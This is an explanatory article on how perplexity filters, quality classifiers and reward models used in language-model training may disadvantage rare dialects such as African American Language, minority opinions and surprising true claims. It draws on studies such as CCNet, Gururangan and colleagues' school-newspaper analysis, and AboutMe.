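# Do quality filters and reward models suppress rare dialects, dissenting views and unusual truths?

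## How curation scores text by how typical it is

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it by having it predict a vast body of existing writing, much of it from the web. Common Crawl, a frequent source, held around 250 billion pages when *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the methods for sorting it. Raw web text contains a great deal of boilerplate, error messages and repetition, and there is too much for people to read, so developers have programs score the pages and keep those that score well. This process is called data curation. Later in training, developers use scoring again to get the model to give good answers. Another program grades the model's answers, and training pushes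 the model towards those with high grades.

Many of these scores favour typical text, meaning text that is easy to predict with a model of ordinary writing. This preference makes sense because a lot of improbable text on the web is rubbish. But text in a dialect with few written pages is also improbable, as are opinions that few people hold and correct statements that contradict what most pages repeat. Researchers can measure how much of each is lost and test whether typicality is the cause.

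### Log-likelihood and perplexity

To find out how typical a text is, a researcher runs a model over it and notes, at each step, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but the product shrinks towards zero within a few lines, so the usual practice is to add their logarithms. The sum is the text's log-likelihood. Dividing it by the number of tokens makes long and short texts comparable, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity turns that average back into an ordinary number by flipping its sign and taking the exponential:

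$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. Their average is −1.39 nats per token, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or about 4. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, describe perplexity as an average "branch factor", the number of words the model is effectively choosing between at each step. In this example, the model was on average as unsure as if it faced four equally likely words. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text predicted with certainty.

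A text's perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text. The closer the text is to the model's training data, the lower its perplexity, so a chat log will have a higher perplexity under a model trained on encyclopaedia articles than under one trained on chat logs. Low perplexity therefore shows only that a text is typical of the writing someone chose to train the model on.

### Choosing documents for pretraining

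Pretraining is the long first stage in which the model only learns to predict text, and it produces the base model. The most direct use of typicality at this stage is the perplexity filter. A developer trains a small model on reference documents presumed good, often Wikipedia, then runs it over the crawl and discards passages with high perplexity. The method is old but still in use. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a suite of French and English models, took French web text already labelled by perplexity (head, middle or tail) and combined those labels with ratings from a quality classifier. It kept three combinations and discarded the rest, including all the tail text, however highly the classifier had rated it.

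A quality classifier scores documents by how closely they resemble chosen examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that converts each document into a list of 384 numbers representing its content. The developer takes equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the crawl and fits a simple statistical model to tell them apart. That model scores every crawled page from 0 to 1 by how much more likely such a page is in the reference set than in the crawl, and the developer keeps the top fraction. Other classifiers use a language model's ratings instead of a reference set. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, a large model rated sample pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller classifier learned to reproduce the ratings.

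Such a score tracks typicality only indirectly. Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that the "quality" it captures is close to similarity of style or subject. Still, when they trained small models on increasingly strict selections, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, though with a mathematical reference set it dipped once the selection became too narrow.

Quality scores can also determine how often a page is repeated in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way for a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with all its data and code. In the paper's example, the bottom 40% of web pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times, so a page just above the cutoff stays in the data but appears far less often than the highest-scoring pages.

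### Rewarding answers in post-training

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, through fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out the standard recipe for the middle step. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a language model refitted to output a single number, then learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

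$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A reward model learns to favour typical text if raters tend to choose it, even though the formula has no term for typicality. Raters show typicality bias when they prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. The reward model might also inherit this preference from the language model it is built on.

Training then raises the reward of the assistant's answers. Left unchecked, this can end in repetition or nonsense that happens to score well, so developers add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty charges the model for departing from its starting distribution, and a weight written β sets the price. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact form:

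$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of an answer *y* is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and *Z* rescales the results to add up to 1. Rare answers are therefore at a disadvantage even under an unbiased reward model. An answer that starts out a thousand times less probable than its rival needs a reward 6.9β higher to become equally probable.

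Lowering β shrinks that handicap but magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose raters pick the more familiar of two answers 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1, and the model initially gives both answers the same probability. The familiar answer ends up with 73% of their combined probability when β is 0.1, and 88% when β is 0.05.

Most preference training still uses a KL penalty, according to Lambert. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped it for long reinforcement learning runs with verifiable rewards, which come from checking whether an answer is correct, for example against a known answer or with a program test. Such a check passes a correct answer however improbable it was.

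### Four kinds of improbable text

If a language model assigns each token in an ordinary sentence a probability of 0.25, the sentence has a perplexity of 4. If the same sentence is written in a dialect that was rare in the model's training data, and each token's probability drops to 0.125, the perplexity rises to 8. A garbled piece of a navigation menu can also have a perplexity of 8, so perplexity alone can't distinguish the dialect from the garbage.

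Unusual opinions and facts behave a little differently, because often only one or two words are unexpected. If nineteen tokens of the sentence keep their probability of 0.25 and a single unexpected word gets 0.001, the perplexity rises only to about 5.3, because it is averaged over all the tokens. A perplexity filter should therefore penalize unusual forms of language more than unusual claims in standard prose. This averaging may not protect such claims from a reward model, which grades the answer as a whole.

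The size of the surprise also doesn't show whether a claim is true. Serrano and colleagues use the example of a sentence about the year the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. A good model gives 1776 a high probability and 1501 a very low one. These probabilities match the truth because a great many pages give the right date. If most pages gave a wrong date, the model would give the right one a low probability. A fluently written but unpopular opinion can get an equally low probability, whether or not it is true.

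So noise, a rare form of language, a rare opinion and a rare true claim can all get the same score. Telling them apart requires information that the probability does not contain, such as a speaker's knowledge of the dialect, a survey of opinion or a check of the facts. *propella-1* (2026), which presents a system for labelling training documents by many separate properties, also notes that perplexity filters reward fluent nonsense and penalise valuable code, conversation and technical writing.

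### Filters that measure something else

Typicality scores usually share a pipeline with other filters, and critics often blame them all together. A page missing from the final corpus may never have been scored by a quality classifier. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a small Hindi model whose developers applied a blocklist of web addresses, a language check and a set of simple rules before using any learned quality score. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, simple rules removed 76% of the pool of web pages, and the English-language filter removed 2.5%.

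The simple rules, or heuristics, count surface features such as length, repetition and symbols. *propella-1* cites a 2025 finding that standard heuristics remove 18% of high-quality tokens. A blocklist of words is a crude measure of offence, because a single listed word removes a whole document, however predictable the rest is. Albalak and colleagues report a warning from the developers of one web corpus that such lists remove legal and medical pages. A toxicity filter also targets offence, but uses a trained classifier instead of a list.

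Language identification is the hardest of these to keep separate. A detector estimates the probability that a page is in English, for example, and can reject English text because it is unusual. C4, an English web corpus from 2020, used a threshold of 99%, while the later Dolma corpus used 50%. Albalak and colleagues point out that a lower threshold reduces the detectors' bias against minority dialects such as African American Language (AAL), which they call African American Vernacular English. Developers can fix this problem with a lower threshold or a better detector, without changing their idea of good writing.

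### Pluralism and calibration

Losses of this kind may show up in the finished model in two ways, one of which is a narrower range of views it can express. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. They differ in how a model handles a survey question that splits a population 70 to 30. A model with Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate, lays out every reasonable answer. A steerable model argues faithfully for either side when asked. A model with distributional pluralism gives the majority answer about 70% of the time and the minority answer about 30% when asked the question many times.

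A model can have one kind of pluralism and lack another. If it always gives the majority view by default but argues the minority view well on request, it is steerable but fails the distributional standard completely. The methods used for each kind also differ. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models fitted to individual users as one route to steerability, and opinion surveys as the usual way to measure distributional pluralism.

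A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. The model may state these probabilities in words, or they may be implied by how it spreads its predictions over the possible answers. Preference training can change the implied probabilities without adding any knowledge. In the example with two equally good answers, a slight preference among raters raised the familiar answer's probability from 50% to 88%.

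### Three tests for a claim of suppression

The charge that a score suppresses rare text bundles together three claims, each of which can be true without the next:

1. Did the score remove the rare text, or mark it down, more often than other text?
2. Was typicality the cause?
3. Did it change the trained model?

Counting the text a filter removes cannot show whether it removes text for being rare, because rare text may come disproportionately from short, messy or repetitive pages that the filter would reject in any dialect. Rare text has to be compared with common text on similar subjects and in similar condition.

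The cleanest evidence on what causes higher scores comes from changing a text's style while keeping its content fixed. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions with three quality classifiers. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a 0-to-5 scale, and about 5 to 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted at the usual cut-off of 3. For the FineWeb-Edu classifier, scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. This is good evidence that presentation alone affects the score, though a model that rewrites a messy page also tidies it, so part of the gain may reflect less noise. The experiment did not test dialects or opinions.

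It is most expensive to find out whether the trained model changes. A filter may cut a dialect's share of the corpus but leave enough for the model to learn it, and post-training may later undo or deepen the effects of pretraining. The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare what they can do, as Nait Saada and colleagues did for science questions. The equivalent for a reward model is to train an assistant against it and see whether the assistant's answers shift, since a lower score for a dialect shows only which way training would push them.

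## Perplexity filtering of web crawls

### How CCNet sorts pages

The labels head, middle and tail, which the *Gaperon* developers used to choose French web text, follow a scheme that Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) set out in *CCNet*. CCNet is a pipeline that Facebook AI built to extract text in many languages from Common Crawl. It handles one monthly snapshot at a time, about 3 billion pages, in four steps:

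1. It deletes paragraphs that repeat across pages. Repeats made up 70% of the text, and many were menus or cookie warnings.
2. It identifies each page's language, and drops the page if no language scores above 0.5.
3. It computes the perplexity of the page's paragraphs under a small model trained on Wikipedia in that language. The developers trained such models for 48 languages.
4. It splits each language's pages into three equal groups: the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail.

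The model in step 3 is a 5-gram model. It counts token sequences in Wikipedia to estimate the probability of a token from the four tokens before it. If Wikipedia articles usually continue "at the end of" with "the", "the" gets a high probability there. For a sequence that never occurs in Wikipedia, the model falls back on shorter sequences. The model is far cruder than a modern language model, but fast enough to score billions of pages on ordinary processors.

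The score worked as a rough guide to quality. Wenzek and colleagues trained word representations (lists of numbers that stand for words) on each third and tested them on analogy puzzles. Accuracy in English was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. The order was the same in Polish, but the gaps were smaller.

The tail held lists of keywords, but also good text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues mention blog comments written the way people speak, and specialist forums full of jargon. They chose not to delete any text based on its score, because some of the tail might be useful. Others who used the pipeline did delete text this way. *CCMatrix* (2019) describes a collection of translated sentences mined only from web pages with low perplexity.

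### What a cutoff does to a dialect

Suppose a page in White Mainstream English (WME), the dialect closest to standard American writing, has an average loss of 3.0 nats per token. Its perplexity is exp(3.0), or about 20. If the same content in AAL has a loss 0.56 nats higher, a gap of the size researchers have measured, its perplexity is exp(3.56), or about 35. A developer who discards every page with a perplexity above 30 would keep only the WME version.

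A constant gap in loss multiplies perplexity by a constant factor, here exp(0.56), or 1.75. With a cutoff of 30, the dialect therefore decides the outcome only for pages that would have scored between about 17 and 30 in WME, since pages below that range are kept in either dialect and pages above it are removed in both. The damage depends on how many pages fall in that range. The gap could well be larger under a model trained only on Wikipedia, where a phrase like "she be working" is rare.

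CCNet already corrects for a similar problem between languages by giving each language its own cutoffs. Wenzek and colleagues chose this approach because they suspected that perplexities differed mainly with the size of each Wikipedia. The English model had more than forty times as much training text as the Gujarati one. Gujarati pages are ranked only against each other, so a penalty they all share doesn't change their ranking. AAL pages are ranked against all other English pages, so their penalty still lowers their rank. Separate cutoffs for dialects would remove most of the penalty in the example, though the developer would first need a reliable way to detect the dialect.

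### Perplexity across sources

Perplexity varies enormously within English. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) divided English text and computer code into 546 domains, such as individual web forums and academic fields. They trained six billion-parameter models with the same settings, each on a different corpus. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on papers from the preprint site arXiv in one collection, and 14 on academic papers in another. The collections overlap in subject matter, but the first contained a great deal of LaTeX, the code that scientists use to typeset formulas.

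The C4 model got worse at predicting 65 of the domains as training went on. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that C4's cleaning rules had removed some kinds of text altogether. If so, a developer who used this model to filter new pages would probably remove the same kinds of text again, because the model would give them high perplexity.

Perplexity also depends on length. Short posts from the social network Gab scored high, while long threads from the message board 4chan scored low, because a model predicts better when it has more preceding text. If most of the AAL in a corpus comes from short posts, some of its high perplexity will be due to their length rather than to dialect. CCNet's 5-gram model largely avoids this problem because it uses at most the four preceding tokens.

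Common words affect perplexity more than rare ones. In one test, about 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of its total loss because they occur so often. A dialect that combines common words differently can therefore raise the perplexity of a whole page.

Paloma directly compares how much a larger model helps across dialects, using tweets that a statistical model had classed as African American or White-aligned from location and census data. A 7-billion-parameter model had a lower perplexity than a 1-billion-parameter model on every domain, but the smaller model was better at predicting 32.1% of the distinct vocabulary entries in the tweets, compared with 8.5% in text from popular websites. For those entries, its advantage held in 77.6% of cases on the African American tweets and 71.3% on the White-aligned ones. The difference is modest, but it gives no reason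 to expect that a larger reference model would treat AAL more fairly.

### Which perplexity band is best to keep

CCNet's results suggest keeping the most predictable text. Later experiments, which trained language models on different perplexity bands, found the opposite.

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, started with 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already passed simple filters. They computed each passage's perplexity with a reference model, then kept 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the data from the bottom, middle or top of the range. They trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each subset and measured its perplexity on held-out text from the same crawl.

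Training on the middle band of perplexity scores worked best. With a reference model of 52 billion parameters, training on the middle 50% improved test perplexity by 0.97% over training on everything, and training on the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. The lowest-perplexity band did worst, and using a larger reference model to select it made the results even worse. The same approach improved a model of 1.5 billion parameters by up to 1.5%.

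Marion and colleagues also tried a small reference model trained on Wikipedia, as in CCNet. Its best selection of data beat the best from a model trained on Common Crawl by 0.69%. That selection was the middle 70% of pages by perplexity, which left out the pages most like Wikipedia.

These gains are small, and test perplexity is a questionable way to measure them. When Marion and colleagues fine-tuned their models for six classification tasks, the model trained on the middle 50% beat the one trained on unpruned data on four tasks, by less than a percentage point each, and lost on two.

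Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues ran a firmer test in *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024). They trained a 125-million-parameter reference model on a random part of a corpus, used it to score the rest, and kept half of the scored text. They then trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on that half and tested them on 33 question-answering tasks. They did this for two corpora, the Pile (22 sources, only 16% general web text) and Dolma (81% Common Crawl). The table gives the average scores of the 1-billion-parameter models, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

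| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Keeping the most predictable half of the data worked worst for both corpora. Keeping the least predictable half worked best for the Pile, and keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma. With these same best selections, the 3-billion-parameter models gained 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma. Test perplexity was misleading for both corpora, because it got worse for the 1-billion-parameter models even as their task scores improved.

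So perplexity filtering does not always favour the most typical text. In the worked example, a filter that kept perplexities between 25 and 60 would drop the WME page and keep the AAL one. The disagreement with CCNet comes partly from what the score measures. Ankner and colleagues point out that perplexity under a reference model trained on a curated corpus measures how closely a page resembles that corpus, while perplexity under one trained on a sample of the data being filtered measures something closer to difficulty. Another reason is that Marion and colleagues began with text that simple filters had already cleaned, so there was less garbage among the high-perplexity pages.

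Keeping less predictable text also removed most of the arXiv papers, medical papers and computer code in the Pile, because they were too predictable. Their shares of the dataset each fell by at least a factor of three, and the filter kept half of the text overall, so at most about a sixth of each remained. The shares of two general web sources nearly doubled. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text did better on average, but its score on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic, fell from 4.88 to 2.91. On Dolma, that score fell from 4.40 to 3.30. Scores this low are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence that the missing code and papers caused the decline.

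Neither team compared dialects, as a separate test of 16 filters has done for AAL.

### Counting tokens instead

Newer English corpora often use methods other than perplexity filtering. According to *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), FineWeb relies mainly on simple rules, and FineWeb-Edu adds ratings from a language model. Researchers still use perplexity as a baseline for new filters, and in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to replace it with a method that needs less compute.

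They object to the cost and reliability of perplexity filtering. A language model learns to predict the kind of text it was trained on, so its probabilities for very different text are hard to trust. It may give repetitive junk a low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict from the last. This criticism applies to rare dialects as much as to noise, since the model was trained on little of either.

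Their alternative ignores context. It counts how often each token occurs in the whole corpus, and divides by the total number of tokens to get the token's prior, its probability before any context is known. For each document *d* it then computes two numbers:

$$\mu_d = \text{mean of } \log p_{\text{prior}}(x_i), \qquad \sigma_d = \text{standard deviation of } p_{\text{prior}}(x_i)$$

where the *x*ᵢ are the document's tokens. The reasoning is that ordinary prose mixes frequent function words, such as "the" and "is", with rarer content words in fairly steady proportions. A page of blank lines has an unusually high mean, a page of stray symbols an unusually low one, and a bare list of nouns tends to have an unusual spread. The filter discards the documents furthest from the corpus median on either number. This is still a test of typicality, with a much simpler model of ordinary text.

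Seo and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma. Averaged over 20 tasks, the score was 5.78 with no extra filter, 8.22 with a perplexity filter that kept the middle half, and 9.20 with the token-frequency filter. Scoring took about 15 minutes instead of 216 GPU hours. On symbolic problems, however, the unfiltered data did best, with 13.22, against 11.13 for token frequencies and 7.91 for perplexity. Both filters seem to have removed useful minority material, but the frequency filter removed less of it or did less harm. (*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* describes Dolma itself as filtered by perplexity, which would make the baseline less neutral. Seo and colleagues list rules, language and toxicity classifiers and the removal of duplicates, but no perplexity filter.)

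The new filter flags less of a minority language's text as that language's share of the corpus grows. Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese text into an English corpus and flagged the 10% of documents with the most extreme mean. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English, the filter flagged nearly all of it. At 20%, it flagged Chinese at about the rate expected by chance. The rate fell more slowly for Turkish, from 50% at a relative size of 1% to 20% at a relative size of 20%.

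Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a model cannot learn a language from a handful of pages. That may be true of Chinese in an English corpus, but it is a poor argument for discarding a dialect of English, which shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with the rest of the corpus. A dialect should also fare better than Turkish under this filter. The filter ignores word order, so it does not penalize unusual combinations of common words, although it might still penalize unusual spellings.

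To test rare vocabulary separately, they inserted invented terms, each made of two very rare tokens, into 1,000 passages of 512 tokens from near the middle of the perplexity range. With six terms per passage, every passage stayed within the middle half of the distribution. That share fell to 98% with seven terms, 91% with eight and 67% with nine. For comparison, they found that a Wikipedia article's title appears about once in every 512 tokens of its text, and they concluded that the filter is robust to rare terms.

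The comparison makes the filter look better than it should, because a technical article may use dozens of rare terms besides the one in its title, and a real specialist text would not usually start from the middle of the range. The test also did not include a perplexity filter, so it does not show whether counting tokens treats rare vocabulary any better than perplexity does. It did not examine unusual facts either. These are often stated in common words, so a sentence with a surprising date or cause can have almost the same token frequencies as the familiar version.

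## Quality classifiers trained to recognise Wikipedia and books

A perplexity filter such as CCNet's learns only from text that its developers consider good. A quality classifier is trained on both that kind of text and ordinary web pages, and learns which features distinguish them. OpenAI built one to select web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Nait Saada and colleagues report that the developers of later models, including Meta's LLaMA and Google's PaLM, used the same kind of filter.

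### The GPT-3 filter

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes the filter in an appendix. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier counts the words on a page, multiplies each count by a weight learned from the examples, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI kept mostly high-scoring pages, plus some low-scoring ones chosen at random.

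This filter is strict. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built a similar one in *The Pile* and calculated that GPT-3's setting would keep about 6% of the crawl. They chose a looser setting that kept 24%.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its description, using an open copy of WebText. They trained it on 240 million words of reference text and 240 million words of Common Crawl, and it classified 92% of held-out text correctly. The reference text came from a narrow range of sources. In the open copy of WebText, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the most coming from the BBC, The Guardian and The Washington Post.

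### Which school newspapers scored higher

To find out whose writing the filter scores highly within a single genre, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They matched each school to census and education data. The articles scored lower overall than professional news, which is unsurprising because the filter was trained on professional news.

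Scores also differed between schools. The table shows how much the average score changed with each characteristic when the others stayed the same, in a regression on 968 schools. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
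| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one public school has 2,000 students and is in a county that is 10% rural, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another has 500 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between these two schools.

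The regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and some of these effects depended on which variables were included. The effect of home values was no longer statistically significant when Gururangan and colleagues added either the schools' racial composition or the local Republican vote. The rural effect remained significant when they added racial composition, but not when they added the Republican vote. The effects of education and school size remained significant in both cases. The share of Black students had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence about AAL, because student journalists may write in WME whatever they speak at home.

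An article's subject affected its score far more than the school's location did. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. An interview with a graduating student about her plans and favourite memories received one of the lowest scores, 0.1 out of 100. A report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 99.

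The regression on schools did not control for subject or length. Students in cities may write longer articles and cover national politics more often, in which case the filter would favour their newspapers even if every student wrote in the same style. The study is therefore good evidence that the filter treats communities unequally, but weaker evidence that differences in language are the reason.

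### Factual news, exam essays and literary prizes

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other judgements of quality. They used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considers factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considers unreliable. Scores for the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). One article, which claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people by pressing shops to turn them away, scored 93.

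This is a rough test, since the ratings apply to whole outlets and unreliable outlets also print true stories. Still, with so many articles, a large difference would have shown up. If a false report in newspaper style can pass the filter, a correct but surprising one in the same style should pass too. The filter doesn't seem to penalise such reports, though it does nothing special to protect them.

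Gururangan and colleagues found a similar result when they used the filter to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' mark was only 0.12. The exam question affected the filter's score much more. Essays averaged 74 when the question was whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and 5 when it was whether it is best to travel in a guided group. Candidates tended to answer the travel question with personal experiences.

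Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower than amateur fan fiction. Some of the prize-winning books came from the same collection that supplied the filter's positive examples. Most of that collection is presumably prose, so even a highly regarded poem differs from the classifier's examples of good text.

### Occupations and regions in AboutMe

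*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of authors than school newspapers do, using the pages on which people and companies describe themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with such a page and used software to extract the site's topic, whether it belonged to an individual or an organisation, the individual's occupation, and the country. They then took another page at random from each site and ran it through ten filters: four quality classifiers with different reference sets, CCNet's perplexity filter, a set of simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, and four English-language detectors.

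For most of the filters, the researchers tried removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. An occupation with average treatment would lose 10% of its pages in the first case and keep 10% in the second. The table lists the two occupations or roles with the highest rates for four of the filters.

| Filter | Lost most when the lowest 10% went | Kept most when only the top 10% stayed |
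|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 type (Wikipedia, Reddit links, books) | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Classifier trained on Reddit links | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |
| Perplexity under a Wikipedia model | Jewellery designers 17%, lighting designers 16% | Law clerks 30%, litigators 26% |

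The choice of reference set matters. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians and prize-winners. Pages with more of their occupation's specialist vocabulary scored higher if the occupation already scored well, but the same or lower if it scored poorly.

The type of filter also matters, even when the reference set is the same. Lucy and colleagues ranked 50 topics by average score and found a correlation of only 0.38 between the rankings from the Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity filter. The perplexity filter's ranking correlated much more strongly (0.86) with that of one of the English detectors.

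Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all four classifiers and on the perplexity filter. Salary was related only to the perplexity filter and the Gopher rules. Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. When only the top 10% of pages were kept, the GPT-3 type of filter kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations' pages. For most filters, the difference also held within topics. This counts against the view that these filters mainly penalise informal writing, since many of the pages they remove are commercial.

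Pages from Asia were the most likely to be removed, but mainly because of the language detectors. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, and the detectors also mistook names of products, people and places for foreign text. Subject matter also contributed, because 29% of Eastern Asian websites belonged to a cluster about equipment and production that generally scored poorly. Asian pages still received the lowest English scores after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic. The quality classifiers' scores depended more on topic than on region, and no filter's scores were significantly related to a country's gross domestic product.

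Lucy and colleagues chose not to examine race or gender, and every page in their data had already passed a lenient English detector, so their results cannot show how filtering affected African American Language (AAL). Other researchers have counted AAL directly in FineWeb-Edu.

### What the score measures

The two Wikipedia filters in AboutMe disagreed because they calculate different things, and Nait Saada and colleagues derive what a classifier calculates. Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of reference documents and crawled pages. A certain kind of page makes up 3 in every 1,000 reference documents and 1 in every 1,000 crawled pages. Of every four such pages in the mixture, three come from the reference set, so a perfectly trained classifier gives this kind of page a score of 0.75. In general, for a page *x*:

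$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

Here *p*ref is the page's probability in the reference set and *p*crawl is its probability in the crawl. The score always rises with the ratio *r*, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by *r*. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

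$$\log r(x)=\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)-\log p_{\text{crawl}}(x)$$

A perplexity filter trained on the same reference set uses only the first term. The classifier's second term raises the score of pages that are unlike ordinary web text. For example, a page from an online shop and an article on medieval law might both have an average log-likelihood of −4.0 nats per token under a model of the reference set. Their perplexity would be the same, about 55, so a perplexity filter would score them equally. Under a model of the crawl, the shop page might get −3.0, because the web is full of similar pages, and the article −4.6. The difference is −1.0 per token for the shop page and +0.6 for the article, so the classifier ranks the article well above the shop page.

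In the earlier example, writing a page in AAL instead of WME lowered its log-probability by 0.56 nats per token. If the drop is the same under both models, the two terms cancel and the classifier applies no penalty. It penalises the dialect only to the extent that the dialect is rarer in the reference set than in the crawl, which seems likely when the reference set is Wikipedia and published books. If a word form is ten times rarer in the reference set, each use of it lowers log *r* by about 2.3, assuming the classifier treats words independently. If AAL were more common in the reference set than in the crawl, using it would raise log *r*.

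By the same reasoning, a page that states a surprising truth, such as a correction to a popular myth, could gain from the ratio if that truth appears more often in Wikipedia than on the web at large. In practice the gain would be tiny, because a single claim hardly changes the page's word counts or the 384-number summary that a classifier might use instead.

The derivation assumes a classifier that separates the two sets as well as possible. Real classifiers also learn accidental differences between the sets. When Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of prompts and GPT-generated answers, as the reference set, the classifier gave higher scores to short pages because OpenOrca's texts are short. The bias disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the crawled examples.

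### The case for filtering

These filters work, but Nait Saada and colleagues show that the usual argument for them is wrong. According to that argument, reference text is ideal for training but too scarce, so developers need to find more text like it.

In tests by Nait Saada and colleagues, stricter selection usually improved models' results on science questions, but the same models did not steadily improve at predicting the reference text. With two of the reference sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. Because the score is a ratio, a reference document that resembles ordinary web text gets a low score, so the filter favours pages similar to the rest of the reference set. The researchers also split one reference set into ten parts by score. As selection became stricter, the models got steadily better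 at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part.

They then tested whether filtered text can be better than the reference text. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl, which was large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used this selection as the reference set for a second classifier, which selected the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on that 1% with the same settings reached 53.8%.

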